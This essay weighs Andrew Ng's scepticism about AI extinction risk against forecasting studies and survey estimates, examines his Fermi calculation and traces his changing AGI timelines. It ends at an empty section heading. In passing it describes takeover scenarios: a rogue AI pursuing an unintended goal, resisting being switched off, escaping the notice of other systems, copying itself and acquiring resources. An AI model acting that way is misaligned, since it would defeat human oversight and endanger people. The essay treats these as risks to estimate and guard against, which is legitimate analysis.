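Ng was right that "it could happen" is a weak argument. Nearly anything could happen, and people who want governments to restrict a useful technology should have to say more. The people he talked to may have found that hard. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports a later discussion in which Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years at 20 per cent and added that such numbers "are all just gut feelings".

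But proof was the wrong standard for Ng to use. The people who signed the extinction statement thought extinction was likely enough to deserve attention. They had not asked anyone to prove it impossible, and someone who disagrees only has to explain why it is too unlikely to deserve attention. People make such arguments all the time about events that have never happened, such as a meltdown at a particular nuclear plant. Ng estimated a probability himself in his Senate statement, where he multiplied one out for a single scenario a page after repeating his remark about proving a negative.

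*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a toy example that helps to separate the two claims. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two sides don't, but you know nothing about the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, because you know of only one star. If someone asks whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, because four sides could have one. Mathematicians call the lower figure belief and the higher one plausibility, and the difference between them measures ignorance.

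Ng's opponents had described plausible ways that AI might cause human extinction, but he wanted a reason to believe that at least one of them could really happen. That is a fair demand, but while nobody knows whether they could happen, it gives no reason to put the risk at zero. The useful response is to investigate them. Ng seems to have agreed in practice, since he told the Senate that government agencies should get money to work out concrete risk scenarios and estimate how likely each one is.

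Who has to produce the evidence also depends on what is being decided. A campaigner who wants to ban something normally has to make the case for a ban. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe, and people don't object that this means proving a negative. Ng had accepted a precaution of this kind when he discussed the pause letter. Its supporters often cited a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on containment rules for research that combined DNA from different organisms. Ng thought the rules had been a good idea because a new disease could have escaped from a laboratory and infected people. He wanted a plausible path from the research to the harm, not proof that the harm would happen or an outbreak first, and he didn't see such a path for AI. This is a better standard than the one in the Halloween letter, and it rightly keeps the debate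 on whether such a path exists.

Another reason to expect the worried side to do most of the arguing is that it has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while sceptics can rely on the record so far. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Forecasting Research Institute had posted a summary of a forecasting study, one reader pointed out that nobody has ever built AGI, a technology that kills everyone, or a supply chain that can run without people. Another added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong.

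But one can count the steps needed for survival as well as those needed for extinction. The worried participants in that study began their own summary with the claim that survival "requires many things to go right". If humanity needs five safeguards to work, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five work is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A sceptic would reply that any one of the five might be enough, in which case the chance that all of them fail is only one in 100,000. The number of steps is the same in both cases, but the result depends on whether safety needs every safeguard or just one. That is a question about how AI systems and institutions work, so neither side can settle it by assigning the burden of proof.

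### Radio waves and space aliens

The alien comparison has some force. Nobody has observed hostile aliens or superintelligent machines, and in both cases a determined worrier can answer every objection by imagining something cleverer. If people treated every unrefuted story of this kind as a reason to act, there would be no end to the threats they had to address.

The comparison also fails in other ways. First, we can say more about the aliens than "I can't prove it", because there are reasons to think the risk is small. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, and people have been broadcasting for little more than a century, so no broadcast has got much further than a hundred light years. For the fear to come true, a civilisation would have to exist within that tiny part of the galaxy, detect a very faint signal, want to destroy its source and be able to cross the distance. Anyone who wants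 to dismiss extinction by AI in the same way needs similar reasons, and the Halloween letter doesn't contain any.

Another difference is that companies are spending heavily to make AI systems more capable, while nobody is trying to bring the aliens here. Researchers can also examine each new system and see what it does, just as people would want to inspect the ships if aliens were sending a faster one every year.

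Unlike the alien story, the worry that AI could cause extinction inadvertently also has a historical record to draw on. Large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and the worried side in the forecasting study started from that fact. One worried participant looked further into how often species had died out after humans appeared, and lowered their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe as a result. This supports Ng's conclusion, because the argument looked weaker to that person after a closer look, but it doesn't support his complaint that the argument is too vague to assess, since the participant was able to investigate it.

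### Did he answer the strongest versions?

The bioweapon scenario is fairly specific. Someone wants to attack with a bioweapon, and AI supplies knowledge they lack. It is unclear how much AI would help and whether a disease could kill everyone, including people in remote places. Ng did not discuss either question in the letter. He returned to bioweapons in his Senate statement, after talking to biologists.

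His account of accidental extinction is harder to defend, because he left out the argument his opponents rely on most. He described an AI system that might wipe people out through lack of awareness. Early humans presumably did not understand what they were doing to the mammoths, but a superintelligence would know more about its effects on people than people do, so ignorance is an unlikely cause. The usual worry is that it would know what it was doing, pursue an unintended goal anyway and resist being switched off. That scenario is more specific and gives a sceptic more to question, such as why training would produce such a goal. In the letter, he does not mention resistance to being switched off, although he has discussed the control of AI systems elsewhere.

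Hinton was also making a more definite argument in public. In a lecture that same month, covered in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he said the rapid advance of language models had alarmed him, and so had an advantage that digital minds have over biological ones. People can copy a digital mind, and the copies can share what they learn. A thousand copies of one model could each study a different subject and then pool their knowledge, whereas a person has to teach others slowly, in words. This is a specific reason to expect AI to overtake people, though it leaves open how or why AI would kill them. Ng could fairly have said so, but he did not mention the argument.

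Lack of space may explain some of this. The letter is about a page long and was written for people who want to learn about AI, and Ng may have heard better arguments than he reported. Still, he had promised his findings, and he wrote only two sentences about what the other side believed. Someone who worries about extinction would recognise the first scenario as their own but would probably want to rewrite the second.

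### Does talk usually change anyone's estimate?

Ng talked to leading experts for months and kept his opinion. This may look suspicious, because the economist and mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people cannot disagree about a probability if they start with the same prior probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on). Each should treat the other's estimate as evidence, and they should end up with the same number. However, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic in real disputes, and that it can be difficult to make honest estimates common knowledge.

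Priors matter a great deal. Suppose two people agree that an argument should multiply the odds of catastrophe by ten. One started at 5 per cent and is now at about 34 per cent. The other started at one in 100,000 and is now at about one in 10,000. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from about 5 percentage points to about 34, and an onlooker would think the second person had not listened.

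The best experiment on the question finished just before Ng began his conversations. It followed a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the forecasters had not had enough time to take in the arguments, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and far more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

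They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and other specialists. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. At the beginning and end, they estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential only if humanity went extinct or collapsed so badly that for a million years there would be fewer than a million people or an annual world economy of less than a trillion dollars.

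| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean, start to end | 0.54% to 0.46% | 28.4% to 23.8% |
| Range at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The eight weeks of argument therefore seem to have persuaded hardly anyone.

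Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's opening point, that survival needs many things to go right. The two groups also largely agreed about progress in AI. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They differed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

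This stemmed from a difference in how they judged arguments. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted reasoning with many theoretical steps, but they said they would respond to demonstrations. One of the questions most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

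Ng's complaint that the arguments were vague fits this pattern closely. But he differs from the study's sceptics, many of whom thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One wrote, "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When asked about the next thousand years instead of this century, the median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity, not far below the concerned group's 40 per cent. Ng saw no meaningful risk of extinction, so he was further from the people he talked to than a typical sceptic in the study would have been.

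The study had only twenty-two participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. The funder, Open Philanthropy, helped to pick the concerned participants. Scientists who have worked with a rival on a joint study give a slightly more hopeful picture. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said that nobody's had, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated. The scientists rarely gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a better idea of when it held. However, they could run an experiment together, which people who disagree about extinction can't do.

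Conversation can shift stubborn beliefs when there are facts to check. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot talked with people who believed a conspiracy theory and answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell substantially and stayed lower. Someone who thinks a document proves a plot can learn that it is a forgery, but Ng and Hinton had no such document to check. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on podcast debates about AI, traces disagreement about existential risk mainly to premises about what causes what, and nobody can yet observe the effects of a superintelligence.

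Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed a general audience at Harvard in March 2026 before and after an event. Soares gave a short talk on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Kestin, a physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60 per cent band to 60–80 per cent. The question asked them to assume that AI companies would go ahead largely unimpeded.

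The size of that change doesn't show much, because Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to come, and some of them may have felt pressure to agree with what they had just heard. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been more willing to consider the counterarguments, such as the possibility that models trained on human writing are better able to interpret human values. Ten experts are too few to establish much, but the two groups had given similar estimates before the talk, so the newcomers didn't move more simply because they had started lower. Ng had been arguing about the subject in public for eight years when he spoke to Hinton, and this evidence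 suggests that one conversation was unlikely to change his mind.

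## What probability has he put on extinction?

Ng's only known public figure for the probability of extinction is in the written statement he submitted to a US Senate forum in December 2023. He gave a chance of one in ten million over the next hundred years for a single scenario in which an AI system takes over. He presented the figure as an example of how to estimate such a risk, though a later news report made it sound more like a forecast.

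### The Senate statement

The forum was the eighth of nine on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held with three colleagues. Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that it would cover the long-term risks of AI and "preventing doomsday scenarios". Participants could submit up to five pages each. Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI systems. A heading in Ng's submission referred to "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

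Ng wanted a better way to judge such fears than citing authorities or averaging people's opinions. He quoted the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that people asked about the chance of a tsunami in California picture one and then tend to overestimate the probability. Ng thought some AI scientists were making the same mistake. He recommended a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that breaks an unfamiliar quantity into parts that are easier to guess, in this case the probability of each step towards a catastrophe.

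His example was the risk of "AI 'taking over' and causing human extinction over the next 100 years". It had three steps:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, deliberately or by accident. Ng put this at less than 0.1 per cent.
- Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it. He put this at less than 1 per cent.
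- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons or by manipulating people into using them. He put this at less than 1 per cent too.

His result was "0.1% * 1% * 1% = 1/10,000,000 chance". He added that at this rate one would expect AI takeover to cause human extinction in about a billion years. The arithmetic is correct if the risk is the same in every century, which is an odd assumption for a technology that changes so fast.

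Ng called the calculation "a hypothetical one to illustrate the process" and said that a more rigorous study would be more accurate. He admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable, including that the rogue system would be one of the top ones. But he labelled each of the three inputs "My estimate" and wrote that he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small" regardless. It seems fair to take one in ten million as his rough guess for that scenario.

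Ng wrote "less than" at each step, so one in ten million is his upper limit for this scenario. He listed people using AI to make a bioweapon as a separate danger and gave no number for it, so the total risk of extinction from AI could be higher.

Ng compared asking an AI for help making a bioweapon to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal. ChatGPT will suggest finding a good coach and training hard, but winning will still be very difficult. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think that making a bioweapon would remain hard even with AI. He also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be producing many cheap new cures before a poorly funded terrorist group could design a dangerous organism. That is a reasonable sign to watch for, but it might come late, because a new drug, unlike a weapon, needs years of trials before anyone can sell it.

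Constantin (2026) brought the figure back into the news in September with *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. She wrote that Ng had put the odds of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in ten million over a century. The number and the period are right, but she left out that the figure covered only one scenario and that he had called it hypothetical.

Her article was prompted by a Bloomberg TV interview in which Ng called the extinction worry "much more science fiction than science", a remark also reported in NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*. NDTV Profit reported that in October he told an audience in New Delhi that it was a "ridiculous statement" for any business to make. Neither report includes a new probability estimate.

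### How good are the three inputs?

Each probability in such a chain has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, so the second input should be the chance that other AI systems miss the rogue one, given that a leading company has already built a system whose goal is human extinction. In that case, the other systems might have the same flaw, because companies train their systems in similar ways, and the builder's own tests would already have failed to catch the problem. If, for illustration, we keep Ng's 0.1 per cent for the first step but put the second at 20 per cent and the third at 10 per cent, the result is one in 50,000, or 200 times his figure.

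His first input also has to cover a whole century. If ten companies each release one top system a year, that makes 1,000 systems. For the chance that any of them goes rogue in this way to stay below 0.1 per cent, the average chance for each has to be about one in a million. In support, Ng said that advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm, and that they were very good at avoiding accidental harm. Both points are about the systems of 2023, so they give little support to a claim that runs to 2123.

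Ng could reply that his chain leaves out other obstacles. People might switch the system off before it acted, its plan might fail, or survivors might hold out somewhere remote. Each of these would lower the probability of extinction further, though other routes to extinction would raise it.

Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the spread of plausible values around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate itself. Suppose each of three independent steps has a probability of either 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and you have no idea which. If you compromise on 1 per cent for each, the risk is one in a million. But there is a one-in-eight chance that all three have the higher value, and then the risk is one in 1,000. Averaging over all eight combinations gives about one in 7,800, nearly 130 times the compromise figure.

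Bates mostly concludes from this kind of reasoning that the risk in our world is probably low. In my example, the risk is at most one in 100,000 in seven of the eight combinations.

 The average is higher only because of the eighth, and anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average.

### How far is he from other estimates?

The table below includes the medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. *The Extinction Tournament* defines "extinction" as a human population below 5,000, so an outcome with a few survivors would still have counted.

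The research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and worded the question in several ways. Kestin and Soares quote a version that asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 per cent within 100 years, the same period Ng used. That figure apparently comes from another version of the question in the same survey. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median probability given for an "extremely bad" outcome if machines reach a high level of intelligence was also 5 per cent.

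Individual figures are less reliable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, but *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 per cent. Axios puts Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent, but for a "catastrophic outcome", which could fall short of extinction.

| Who and when | Event and period | Estimate | Multiple of Ng's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
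| Ng, 2023 | Extinction in one takeover scenario, 100 years | 0.00001% | 1 |
| LeCun, listed in 2025 | "Doom", no period given | Below 0.01% | Below 1,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI, by 2100 | 0.38% | 38,000 |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Same | 3% | 300,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no period | 5% | 500,000 |
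| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Same | 16.2% | 1.6 million |
| Hinton, reported in 2026 | "Doom", no period given | 10–20% | 1–2 million |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans, within a decade | Above 10% | Above 1 million |

Different definitions probably explain only a small part of these gaps. If Ng's scenario made up only a hundredth of the total risk of extinction from AI, the total would be one in 100,000, and the median superforecaster's estimate would still be 380 times as high. Adjusting for the time period widens the gap with Hubinger. If the risk is spread evenly, one in ten million per century is about one in 100 million per decade, so Hubinger's estimate is at least ten million times Ng's.

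Ng's figure is low even for a sceptic. It is a tenth of the lowest final estimate among the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, though one of those sceptics started with an estimate well below Ng's. The study's question also covered a somewhat wider range of disasters.

None of this shows that he is wrong, since a survey measures opinion. We also don't know whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them. A claim of one in ten million is even harder to check, because we would need tens of millions of similar forecasts to find out whether such events are that rare.

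But Ng has a point about averages. If nine people say 0.1 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the mean is about 9 per cent, a figure none of them believes. The mean in the 2023 survey was three times the median, which suggests some very high answers pulled it up.

The answer format can matter even more. A survey connected with the tournament asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and one in 30 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* wondered whether the percentage format alone explained the high estimates for AI. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, but nobody in the discussion could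 say how much smaller.

This supports Ng's suspicion that people give inflated numbers for unlikely disasters, but it also shows that they can give numbers far too small. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of about one in 10,000 per century. One in 30 million is much too low for all causes together, so the odds format doesn't eliminate bias.

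### Expected deaths

With a world population of 8.2 billion, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to 820 expected deaths:

8,200,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 820

This figure averages a near-certainty that nobody dies this way with a tiny chance that everybody does. The same calculation gives about 31 million expected deaths using the superforecasters' median probability and 246 million using the experts'.

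If a government would spend $10 million to prevent one expected death, removing all of the risk in Ng's scenario would be worth $8.2 billion, and a programme that removed 1 per cent of it would be worth $82 million. At the superforecasters' median, removing 1 per cent of the risk would be worth about $3 trillion. These sums leave out everyone who would have been born later, which many people who worry about extinction consider most of the loss. Still, the research funding Ng asked the Senate for doesn't contradict his own figure.

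### A hundredfold change that nobody would hear

The figure is so small that Ng could revise it a great deal without changing what he says in public. For example, he could see evidence that is 100 times more likely if the takeover scenario is going to happen than if it isn't. That evidence should multiply his odds by 100, from one in ten million to one in 100,000. Expected deaths would rise from 820 to 82,000, but "vanishingly small" and "science fiction" would still be natural descriptions.

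A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would take him to about one in 1,000, where those phrases become harder to defend. Someone comparing his remarks from 2023 and 2026 therefore can't tell from the words alone whether his estimate stayed the same or rose a hundredfold. To reach 1 per cent, he would have to multiply his original odds by about 100,000. Most evidence is far weaker than this. When the tournament's superforecasters were told to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, they slightly more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk. A fourfold increase would take Ng to one in 2.5 million.

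### What if the reasoning is wrong?

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general problem with tiny probabilities in their paper *Probing the Improbable*. When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger than the probability it arrives at. One of their cases was the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. The full probability has two parts:

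P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Take Ng's one in ten million as the risk if his reasoning is sound. For illustration, give his reasoning a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and suppose the risk in that case is 0.1 per cent:

0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The total is about one in 100,000, and about 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of error. Making Ng's three inputs a thousand times smaller would hardly change the total. With the same 0.1 per cent, he would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure of his reasoning to reduce the error term to one in ten million. Ng himself called some of his assumptions debatable, so even 99 per cent confidence in his reasoning is generous.

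A sceptic can reply that this method would inflate any imagined danger. The same two inputs also give a probability of about one in 100,000 that radio waves will lead hostile aliens to Earth. A thousand such stories would add up to a risk of about 1 per cent per century, even though nobody has learned anything new about any of them. Philosophers call an extreme case of this Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence threatens you with a harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

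The reply is right that 0.1 per cent can't be the default probability for every scenario. If Ng's calculation is flawed, we have to rely on what else we know, which gives much less reason to fear aliens than AI. Careful forecasters mostly put the risk from AI above 0.1 per cent. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) compares AGI with other cases instead of reasoning through a chain of steps. The comparisons give a starting estimate of 5 to 60 per cent for AGI gaining control of the resources people now control, and a good deal less for extinction. Freitas Groff concludes that the worry about AGI isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, but calls the exercise rough and dependent on subjective judgements.

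So 0.1 per cent is a defensible input for AI, though a determined sceptic doesn't have to accept it. If someone thinks the risk would be only one in a million even if Ng's reasoning were flawed, their total is about one in nine million, almost the same as Ng's figure. But they need a separate reason for the one in a million, because the three-step calculation can't support it.

Possible errors affect high estimates too, but much less. If someone's argument gives a 50 per cent chance of extinction, the same 1 per cent chance of a flaw and 0.1 per cent fallback only lower it to 49.5 per cent. That doesn't make 50 per cent a better estimate, and it would be more realistic to give that argument a much larger chance of a flaw than 1 per cent. But a figure as low as one in ten million requires far more confidence in its reasoning than three rough guesses can provide.

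## Does he still think human-level AI is far away?

Yes, though he seems to expect it sooner than he once did. According to accounts of his views from before 2020, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, but since 2023 he has spoken of decades. He also defines AGI very strictly, so he could agree with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about everything today's systems can do and still reject Huang's claim that AGI has arrived.

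### From a century to a few decades

Ng has long believed that AGI is possible. In 2010 he urged Google's leaders to train neural networks on vast amounts of data, and suggested that this could lead to AGI. He told TIME in 2023 that he was "quite bullish about AGI, even back then". In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an undated letter to readers of his newsletter, he expected learning algorithms "likely yet to be invented" to achieve AGI someday.

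The longest estimates of how far away human-level AI is come from other people's summaries of Ng's views. The Wall Street Journal opened an interview with him after he left Baidu, *AI Guru Andrew Ng on the Job Market of Tomorrow*, by saying that sentient AI "may take hundreds of years to develop". The description of a 2019 Exponential View podcast episode, *Creating an AI-First Business with Andrew Ng*, said AGI was at least another 100 years away. An undated summary from Samsung Catalyst, an investment fund, concludes that AGI is too distant to be worth worrying about yet.

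In 2023 Ng gave a range for when AGI might arrive, both to LeCun and in a talk at Stanford that apparently dates from the same year. In the talk he called AGI "still decades away, maybe 30 to 50 years, maybe even longer", according to the transcript on Readwise. In his letter *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, which probably dates from early 2024, he thought it was "at least decades away".

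In 2026, Ng still said human-level AI was decades away, first in a Fast Company interview in February and then on the Silicon Valley Girl podcast in August. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* covered the interview. NetEase's *吴恩达最新播客:AI 恐慌是被制造出来的* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the podcast, reports the same estimate.

The table counts "hundreds" as at least 200 years and "decades" as at least 20.

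| When | What he was dating | Wording | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | AI that turns evil | Maybe hundreds or thousands of years | 2215 or later |
| October 2019 | AGI | At least another 100 years (the show's words) | 2119 or later |
| 2023 | AGI | "Maybe 30 to 50 years, maybe even longer" | 2053 to 2073, or later |
| Early 2024 (probably) | AGI | "At least decades away" | 2044 or later |
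| February and August 2026 | AGI | Decades away (as reported) | 2046 or later |

The early figures are a poor baseline for the apparent shift of more than a century in Ng's forecast. Most of them concern sentient or evil AI, and the one that concerns AGI may not be in his words. In the 2023 conversation with LeCun, he gave thirty or fifty years for AGI and "decades or maybe centuries" for an AI that escapes. He may always have thought that the danger would come much later than AGI.

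The figures also suggest that "hundreds of years" was a manner of speaking. "Hundreds or thousands" and "at least 100" differ by a factor of ten or more, and people don't revise a calculated forecast that casually. Still, his outlook did change, because in the 2023 Stanford talk he hoped to see AGI "in our lifetimes".

We can infer much less from his wording since 2023. Someone who expected AGI in 30 to 50 years then, and hasn't changed his mind, should now expect it in 27 to 47 years. "Decades away" fits that range, but it would also fit if he had shortened his estimate to 20 years.

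### How much depends on the definition?

Ng's definition of AGI covers any intellectual task a human can do, and the word "any" makes it very demanding. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the dates when AI first matches people at each task, then

date of AGI = the latest of T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

so a single stubborn task can delay AGI by decades. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, which Stellar Moments summarised, Ng gave two examples of such tasks, spending five years on a PhD thesis and learning to drive a truck through a jungle in minutes.

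Huang was answering a different question. In March 2026, the podcast interviewer Lex Fridman asked him how far AI was from being able to start, grow and run a company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to NDTV's *'I Think We've Achieved AGI'*. He was thinking of something like a simple app that becomes a sudden hit and fades after a couple of months. He put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

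When the Silicon Valley Girl host raised Huang's claim, Ng attributed the disagreement to differing definitions, according to The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026). That seems right, because an AI that can make a hit app may not be able to write a thesis, and Huang's remark about Nvidia shows that he doesn't think agents can do everything people do.

Ng has warned for years about companies that use weaker definitions of AGI. In the *Easiest Way* letter he recalled a robot that recognised itself in a mirror, which led journalists to report that it was self-aware. He feared that the public would likewise read too much into a claim of AGI when a machine had met only a narrow definition. He said in August that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had also given OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. The companies have since renegotiated the deal, and The AI Wire reports him saying that the incentive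 is gone.

But a strict definition doesn't explain why Ng expects such a long wait. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses one at least as strict. In January 2026 he said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including those that let Einstein find a new theory of physics and Picasso a new kind of art, as well as physical skills. He thought it was five to ten years away. A few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. The psychologist Gary Marcus quotes both statements in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026). Marcus accepts the definition but doesn't expect AGI this decade.

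Ng disagrees with Huang over terminology, but he expects a longer wait for AGI than Hassabis does because he thinks something important is missing. He told TIME he was "very confident" that scaling up existing transformer networks, the design behind today's chatbots, would not be enough. In late 2025 he told NBC News, in *An AI pioneer says the technology is 'limited' and won't replace humans*, that training still involved too much complicated manual work to lead to AGI by itself. He said people underestimate how much effort goes into preparing data so that a system can learn one set of things. At Davos he said AGI would need breakthroughs that nobody could yet identify.

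He may well be right about that, but, as in 2015, nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. "Decades" and Hassabis's five to ten years are both reasonable guesses.

### The Turing-AGI Test

At the start of 2026, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposed checking claims of AGI with a Turing-AGI Test. He named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation. Ng thought Turing's version rewarded the wrong thing. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran it, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges.

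In Ng's version, the AI or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work and keeps the plan secret beforehand. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. The secrecy matters because developers tend to tune their systems, at least indirectly, to published tests.

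Ng's test is better than most because it measures whether a system can learn a job. But he doesn't specify how many jobs the AI has to do. A system that could do only 86 per cent of jobs would still succeed at all 20 of 20 randomly chosen ones about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so even a perfect score on 20 jobs wouldn't rule out failure at a fair number of others.

The test is also easier to meet than Ng's definition. It covers work that someone could do remotely in a few days, which excludes writing the five-year thesis and driving the truck. An AI could therefore pass the Turing-AGI Test long before it meets Ng's definition of AGI. He justified the test by saying that the public takes AGI to mean computers that can do "most or all knowledge work". If he wants to know when AI will transform the economy, the test may be the more useful standard. He has said that AGI is decades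 away, but we can't tell from that when he expects a system to pass the test.

### The thesis, the truck and the unwritten facts

Ng's two examples have not held up equally well. In 2017 he told a Stanford audience that he saw no clear path to AI making complex inventions, according to The Singju Post's transcript. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work that goes into a thesis. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If mathematicians find that even a few of the manuscripts are original and important, it will be hard to argue that AI can't produce the core of a mathematics thesis.

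Other fields look harder for AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A doctoral student also has to choose a question worth years of work and notice when the answer is wrong, and this evidence suggests AI is still weak there.

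The truck example combines learning fast with acting in the physical world. ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that an AI must work out as it plays, tests the learning part. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) reported in April that top models scored below 1 per cent when the test came out. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with added software that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working information. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. The puzzles involve no physical terrain or danger, but they do measure fast learning, which is central to Ng's example, and the top score in the standard setup rose from below 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in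 about six months.

AI is even further from human ability in physical tasks. Ng gave one reason in an October 2023 talk (Stanford eCorner, 2023). Text on the internet resembles the text in people's own documents, so a model trained on the first can do well on the second. But every robot is different, so it is hard to collect enough data for any one of them. In January 2026 Hassabis also thought that robotics was still far from human ability.

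In August Ng added a third gap, which he calls the human "context advantage". For example, a salesperson remembers the look on a customer's face at a certain price, but nobody has written that down where an AI could read it. He expects this advantage to last well beyond the next few years. It limits what AI can do in an office, but it is a gap in information more than in intelligence. A company could close some of it by recording more of what happens.

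### What happens to the Mars comparison?

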